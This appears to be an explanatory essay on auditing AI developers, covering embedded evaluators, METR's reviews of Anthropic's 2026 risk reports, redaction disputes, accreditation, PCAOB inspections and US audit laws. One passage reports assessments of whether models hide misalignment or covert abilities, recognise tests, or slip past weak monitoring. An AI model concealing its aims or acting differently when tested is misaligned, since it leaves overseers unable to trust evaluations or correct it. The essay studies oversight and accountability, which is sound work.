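Yet Chiodo also warns that evaluators who get a badge and a desk and join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators could help, but the Gujarat rules already limited how long an auditor could stay with a plant, and false reports were still common.

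The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, lists five safeguards:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control. AI companies don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
2. Each company admits several evaluation organisations and lets them say where they disagree.
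3. Evaluators can speak directly to the company's board and publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Redactions are temporary and protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customer data, privacy, security and public safety.
4. Evaluators have protection against retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding if their findings are unflattering.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with employees.

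Several signatories run evaluation organisations and would benefit from such work, but the conditions address real weaknesses. For example, under the first condition, Accenture's suitability would depend on how much other business it does with Anthropic.

Redaction is the hardest condition to settle. According to Krywko, Amodei's proposal lets Anthropic remove information that is proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company defeats the purpose of the audit by reserving this right at the outset. Edwards expects redactions to depend on political and commercial interests. The forum also accepts redactions to protect intellectual property, so its most important difference from Amodei's proposal may be its time limit.

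### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating what evaluators could publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that evaluators it already knew decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed only secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

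The negotiators had also discussed having company staff watch the evaluators, and banning evaluators from working at two companies at once. Either measure would protect secrets, but employees may speak less freely in front of a colleague, and an evaluator with only one client has more to lose by offending it.

Two sets of METR reviews show how the terms worked in practice. The first, published on 20 October, examined Anthropic's claim that its July 2026 models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. In support, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent much of the possible harm. It also concedes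 that the models might have stronger covert abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

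Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, and did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented, but did not change its conclusions. Even an unused veto can influence a report, because evaluators may soften a draft in advance, but this review is critical enough that it shows little sign of softening.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that there are six evaluators and that Anthropic can't veto their findings.

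On 5 November, METR published two documents based on much deeper access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

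METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings relied on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check METR's interpretation of it, and METR says much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

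Removing the veto did not make the evidence public. The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, while the November team saw far more material that Anthropic had a commercial reason to protect. Deeper access can make an evaluator's verdict better informed but harder for others to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much evidence as they can, partly because outside scientists may not be able to tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one by the verdict alone.

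### Employees who talk to evaluators

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Suppose a developer at the lender tells the auditor that a known fault in the payslip reader went unrepaired for months, and the lender then dismisses the developer for sharing confidential information. The developer may have broken a rule, or the lender may be punishing an unwelcome answer, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which. Either way, colleagues would probably hesitate to answer the auditor's questions.

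In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for private conversations with staff, but the letter's protection against retaliation covers only the evaluators. Employees need that protection too, along with written rules on what they may share with evaluators.

### Shared friends and funders

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to AI companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR.

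METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at these companies are well suited to evaluating their models.

METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges credits METR for its candour but argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

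An auditor that refuses the companies' money avoids the most direct financial pressure, but its donors may still have a stake in the companies. For example, how much Redwood Research's funder gives in future depends on the stock market listings of two AI companies. The effect of shared beliefs is harder to assess. People who worry about AI catastrophes may be stricter with a company than other evaluators, or may trust it too readily because its staff share their worries. Admitting evaluators from different backgrounds, as the forum's second condition requires, would make either tendency easier to notice.

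### A contract for the lender's auditor

The best arrangement for the lender would be for a regulator or pooled fund to choose the auditor. If neither exists, the lender's board should do it, and not the executive who runs the lending system. The fee should be fixed and high enough to pay for the work. Suppose that a firm offers to do the audit for £10,000, and the plan includes the 670 hours of reading needed to label 20,000 applications. That would be about £15 an hour before any other costs, so the firm probably doesn't intend to read them all. The contract should also let a second firm back-check a random share of the results. (The sums and periods in this example are invented.)

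The contract should name the parts of the system that the audit covers, including the payslip reader, the conversion script, the decision model and decisions that staff override. The auditor can add a question if the evidence points to one, but the lender can't remove one. For example, if a complaint in the second month suggests a problem with brokers' applications, the auditor shouldn't need the lender's permission to investigate.

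An appendix should list the files, systems and staff the auditor can reach, and say that the auditor chooses its own samples. The lender has ten working days to meet a request, after which the auditor can record a refusal in the report. Employees can speak to the auditor without a manager present, and the lender promises not to punish anyone for an answer within the written rules.

**Publication.** The auditor publishes its report on a fixed date, whatever it has found. The lender gets the draft two weeks earlier to correct factual errors and write a reply, but has no veto. METR published both its original review of the February risk report and an updated one, and described the differences. The lender's auditor should do the same, so that readers can see what changed after the lender's comments.

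**Redaction.** The lender can ask the auditor to remove applicants' personal data, scoring rules that people could exploit, and details of a weakness the lender hasn't yet fixed. For example, if the payslip reader accepts a certain kind of forgery, the lender can ask to remove the explanation of how to make one, but not the fact that the reader accepts it. An independent lawyer settles disagreements within a week. Redactions for an unfixed weakness expire after six months, while those for personal data are permanent. The auditor marks every cut in the report and states whether a conclusion depends on it. The board and the regulator receive the full text.

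Before the work starts, the lender pays the whole fee into an account held by a third party. The lender can dismiss the auditor only for listed reasons, such as leaking applicants' data or missing deadlines through its own fault. A dismissed auditor can tell the regulator and the public why it thinks it lost the contract, and must give its files to its successor. Without these terms, the lender could end an audit as soon as the first bad results appeared.

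**Later employment.** Nobody who works on the audit can discuss a job with the lender until the audit ends, or take one for a year afterwards. Koivula and Tlaie warn that the prospect of such a job can make assessors less critical, as it can with regulators. The auditor's staff should also declare any shares in the lender or its model supplier, earlier jobs at either company, and close relationships with people who work there.

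## Accrediting and inspecting auditors

The lender's contract limits its power over the auditor, but it doesn't show whether the auditor is any good. An outside body can check this in two ways. In accreditation, it examines an audit firm's staff, methods and independence before the firm takes on work. In inspection, it reopens finished audits and checks whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Inspection can catch a firm that passes accreditation and then skips steps in its audits, but only after people have relied on the report.

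### How the US inspects accountants

Until 2002, large US accounting firms reviewed each other, much like Hurwicz's circle of guards. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review as the Enron scandal was breaking. Congress then passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

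An accounting firm must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board before it can audit companies listed in the US. The board sets standards for these audits and can fine firms, bar individuals or cancel a registration. Its inspectors visit a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years otherwise. They choose which audits to examine, read the working papers and question the staff. Fees from listed companies and brokers fund the board.

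The inspectors' main measure is the share of audits in which the firm did not gather enough evidence for its opinion. Among the audits they reviewed, that share was 40% in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest US firms, it fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors mostly pick audits they consider risky. Missing evidence also doesn't mean that a company's accounts were wrong, since the company may have reported the value of its inventory correctly even if the auditor never counted it.

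Inspection works badly if firms know which audits the inspectors will choose. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of planned inspections through current and former employees of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects US audit firms. KPMG staff then reviewed some of those audits again and revised the working papers. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating on staff exams.

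### Whether inspection improves audits

Some countries did not let the board inspect audit firms on their territory. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors the board could inspect with auditors it could not, among those auditing foreign companies listed in the US. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in a client's financial controls. Inspection access was not assigned at random, so other differences between the countries may explain part of the result.

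China gave the board full access for the first time in 2022. Inspectors found deficiencies in all four audits they reviewed at KPMG's firm in mainland China, and in three of four at PwC in Hong Kong. Eight audits are a small sample, but these rates are far higher than at the same networks' US firms, which the board had inspected for almost 20 years.

In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2017) found that after inspectors had found more deficiencies in a firm's audits of financial controls, the firm reported more weak controls, mainly at clients whose accounts did contain errors. This is encouraging because an auditor under inspection could instead protect itself by criticising every client.

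The randomised experiment in Gujarat is stronger evidence that rechecking an auditor's work can help, although back-checks were only one part of the experiment. The accounting studies suggest that inspection helps even when the client still pays the auditor.

### AI auditors in 2022

AI auditing had almost no accreditation or inspection of auditors when *Who Audits the Auditors?* surveyed the field in 2022. The paper identified 438 people at 189 organisations who worked on audits or closely related subjects, and received 152 survey responses. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit themselves, and most respondents were in the US.

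Only 7% of the auditors said they used a standardised framework and set of tools. The researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their methods or results. Seven provided some documentation, including four who provided results. Several said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from sharing anything. An inspector would have lacked a common standard to apply and, in most cases, any published work to review.

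Nearly all respondents (95%) wanted the law to require audits, but accreditation was unpopular. Asked to rank 13 possible regulations, 75 people put accreditation of auditors last. The researchers recommended considering it anyway, because many auditors worried that others in the field did careless work. They also warned that accreditation could become a formality, or could shut out journalists and community groups, who have exposed some of the most serious faults.

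Accreditation also doesn't make an operator act on the findings. In the survey, 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the operator never made.

### Accreditation today

Since July 2025, the international standard ISO/IEC 42006 has set requirements, including competence and impartiality, for one kind of AI auditor. These auditors are firms that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI responsibly. National accreditation bodies check the firms, and accreditation bodies in different countries evaluate each other.

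A certificate under this system applies to the lender's management, not to its model. The certifier would check, for example, that the lender has a procedure for investigating complaints about refusals. The lender could pass even if its payslip reader misses many applicants' second jobs. The standard also doesn't require the certifier to show how many faults its own software can find.

The EU is working on requirements for evaluators whom developers of the most capable general-purpose models hire under its code of practice. To inform these requirements, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts in June 2026 to an online workshop, planned for 15 July, on how independent and qualified these evaluators should be. The workshop did not cover experts the Commission can appoint to evaluate models.

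Neither project would give the lender's applicants an accredited auditor. The AI Act lets the provider of a credit-scoring system assess for itself whether the system meets the rules for high-risk AI.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes an "auditor of auditors", a separate body that would check the firms auditing the leading AI companies, as the PCAOB checks accountants.

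### Inspecting an audit done by software

An inspector of AI audits would need to see the auditor's working papers as well as its final report. These papers should include the audit AI's exact version and instructions, every test it ran or refused to run, and the findings that people later rejected. If the auditor has kept a working copy of the AI, the inspector can also rerun the audit, which isn't possible with an accountant's past judgement.

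In an invented example, an audit firm examines 60 lenders a year and does a poor job on ten of them. An inspector who reopens five audits at random has about a 61% chance of picking at least one of the ten. But if the firm uses the same audit AI for every audit and the AI misreads payslips from people with two jobs, the fault could affect all 60. The inspector could then find it in any of the files, but only by comparing the audit AI's answers with correct ones, because the paperwork could be complete in every case.

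A licensing body should test an audit firm's tools as well as the firm itself. It could check whether each applicant's audit AI finds planted faults, and license only the version that passes.

The accrediting body should set a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-alarm rate, and let each firm choose how to meet them. If every firm had to use the same approved tool, a second firm would tend to miss the same faults as the first.

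Setting those rates will be hard. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that researchers still struggle to design evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to. There is also little agreement about which risks matter most. It is easier to license auditors of systems that read payslips, where people can check the answers, than auditors who judge whether a model might cause a catastrophe.

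Financial auditing has no separate test for AI tools either. In November 2026, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board published the first of four guides on applying its quality standards to AI tools. Umesh (2026), in *IAASB issues initial guidance on AI tools in audit quality management*, reports that the guides add no new requirements. The first guide defines an AI tool and its life cycle and lists factors for judging its risks. The guide on checking tools before use is due in early 2027, and the one on monitoring them afterwards is due in July or August. Accounting firms remain responsible for the quality of their audits, whatever software they use.

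### US rules in December 2026

The US has a voluntary national agreement, several state laws and some federal bills. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises the state laws. The coalition is an advocacy group that advised legislators on some of those laws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed federal proposal.

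| Measure | Who can audit | Who checks the auditor | Must the tools pass a check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An "independent" auditor or evaluator, with no further definition | No outside body | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | An independent third party | The coalition mentions no licensing body | The coalition mentions no such check |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Anyone on a state register | The state, using standards it has yet to set | Depends on those standards |
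| Virginia, HB 797 | Undecided, as a commission is studying licences | Possibly a state agency | Undecided |
| FRONTIER Act, not yet law | For the largest developers, a licensed organisation | The Department of Commerce | Yes, as part of the licence application |

**The accord.** President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, on 29 September. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of oversight:

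1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

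The companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies will have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027. These standards cover the companies' own safeguards, not the auditors. The companies also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. The committee could question a weak audit, but its members are directors of the company being audited.

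Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep their promise even if one hired a demanding evaluator and the other hired a firm that had helped design the safeguards and let it examine only a few of them. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships and independent reviews of auditors' work.

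Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain customers if the government required accreditation. Federal News Network's commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) also calls for rules for auditors, partly to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones, and its author works in the same business. Their commercial interest is a reason for caution about the remedy, since strict accreditation can keep out competitors. It doesn't weaken the criticism, which anyone can check against the two-page accord.

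Illinois requires developers of frontier models to have an independent audit every year, and sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results. California's two laws concentrate on the auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups to set standards for independent verification organisations, the usual American name for these auditors. AB 1405 creates a register and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. The sponsors amended the two bills in June so that they would work together, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). Virginia could consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

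California's register could cause the problem that the 2022 researchers feared. Depending on how the state defines an audit, journalists who tested a company's model without its permission, as ProPublica did with Northpointe's risk scores, might have to register first. The state could avoid this by requiring registration only for audits that a company pays for or uses to meet a legal requirement.

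An older Californian law, SB 53, lets AI companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that government bodies can verify. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as a first step and says that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with support from both parties. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

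The bill provides for two kinds of audit. A large frontier developer would hire a third party each year to check that it follows its own published safety framework. The third party would need proven competence, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also face assessments by a licensed verification organisation. The organisation would also judge whether the framework and the developer's other precautions are good enough.

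To get a licence, an organisation would have to disclose its funding and show that it is independent of the AI industry. It would also submit a plan describing its benchmarks, technologies and methods, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep up with new models. An under secretary of commerce would have to find every part of the plan adequate. An audit AI would presumably count as one of the technologies, so this review comes closer than the other US measures to validating one. However, an official could approve a well-written plan without measuring how many faults the software finds. The regulations the bill calls for could add such a test.

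The government could revoke a licence if the organisation departed from its plan, lost its independence or used obsolete methods, or if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The organisation would keep its licence if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This defence is fair, but it gives auditors a reason to list every weakness they can imagine, so the government would need to count false alarms as well as missed faults.

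Under the bill, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. This standard would be difficult to inspect because two competent organisations could disagree about whether a developer meets it, just as METR and Anthropic disagreed about Anthropic's safeguards.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes an earlier draft that would have put the director of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation in charge of licensing. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, which campaigns for verification organisations, supports the general approach because these organisations would have to test the models with their own tools as well as review a company's paperwork. Fathom notes that proposals differ on what should follow a bad result. The draft would let attorneys general ask a court to intervene,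 Anthropic wants the government to be able to block a model's release, and OpenAI would give the government a mainly advisory role.

A more modest Senate bill, the VET AI Act, deals with assurance for AI systems in general. Its text, on congress.wiki, defines external assurance as an independent and impartial evaluation. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidelines, which could help auditors of ordinary systems such as the lender's. The FRONTIER Act would not cover the lender, which doesn't develop frontier models.

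### New York City's hiring audits

New York City requires bias audits of software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote, but it has done little to enforce the law since enforcement began in July 2023. Before using such a tool, an employer must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary that includes the impact ratios. The auditor can't have helped to develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the law doesn't require auditors to have a licence, and it doesn't set up inspections of their work.

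In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, and one that decides it is exempt doesn't have to tell anyone. The public therefore can't distinguish an employer with no such tool from one that uses a tool and ignores the law, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

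The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. Applicants may not know that software scored them, and those who do may struggle to report it. In December 2025, the Office of the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, which found that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools did not reach the right place.

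The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The difference suggests that the department needed better training or clearer criteria for its reviewers, as well as more complaints.

A register of auditors like California's would not have solved this problem, because an employer that never hires an auditor wouldn't appear in any auditor's records. To find such employers, the city would need a register of hiring tools in use, or a rule that employers must explain in writing why they consider a tool exempt. Inspectors could then check a random sample of those explanations.
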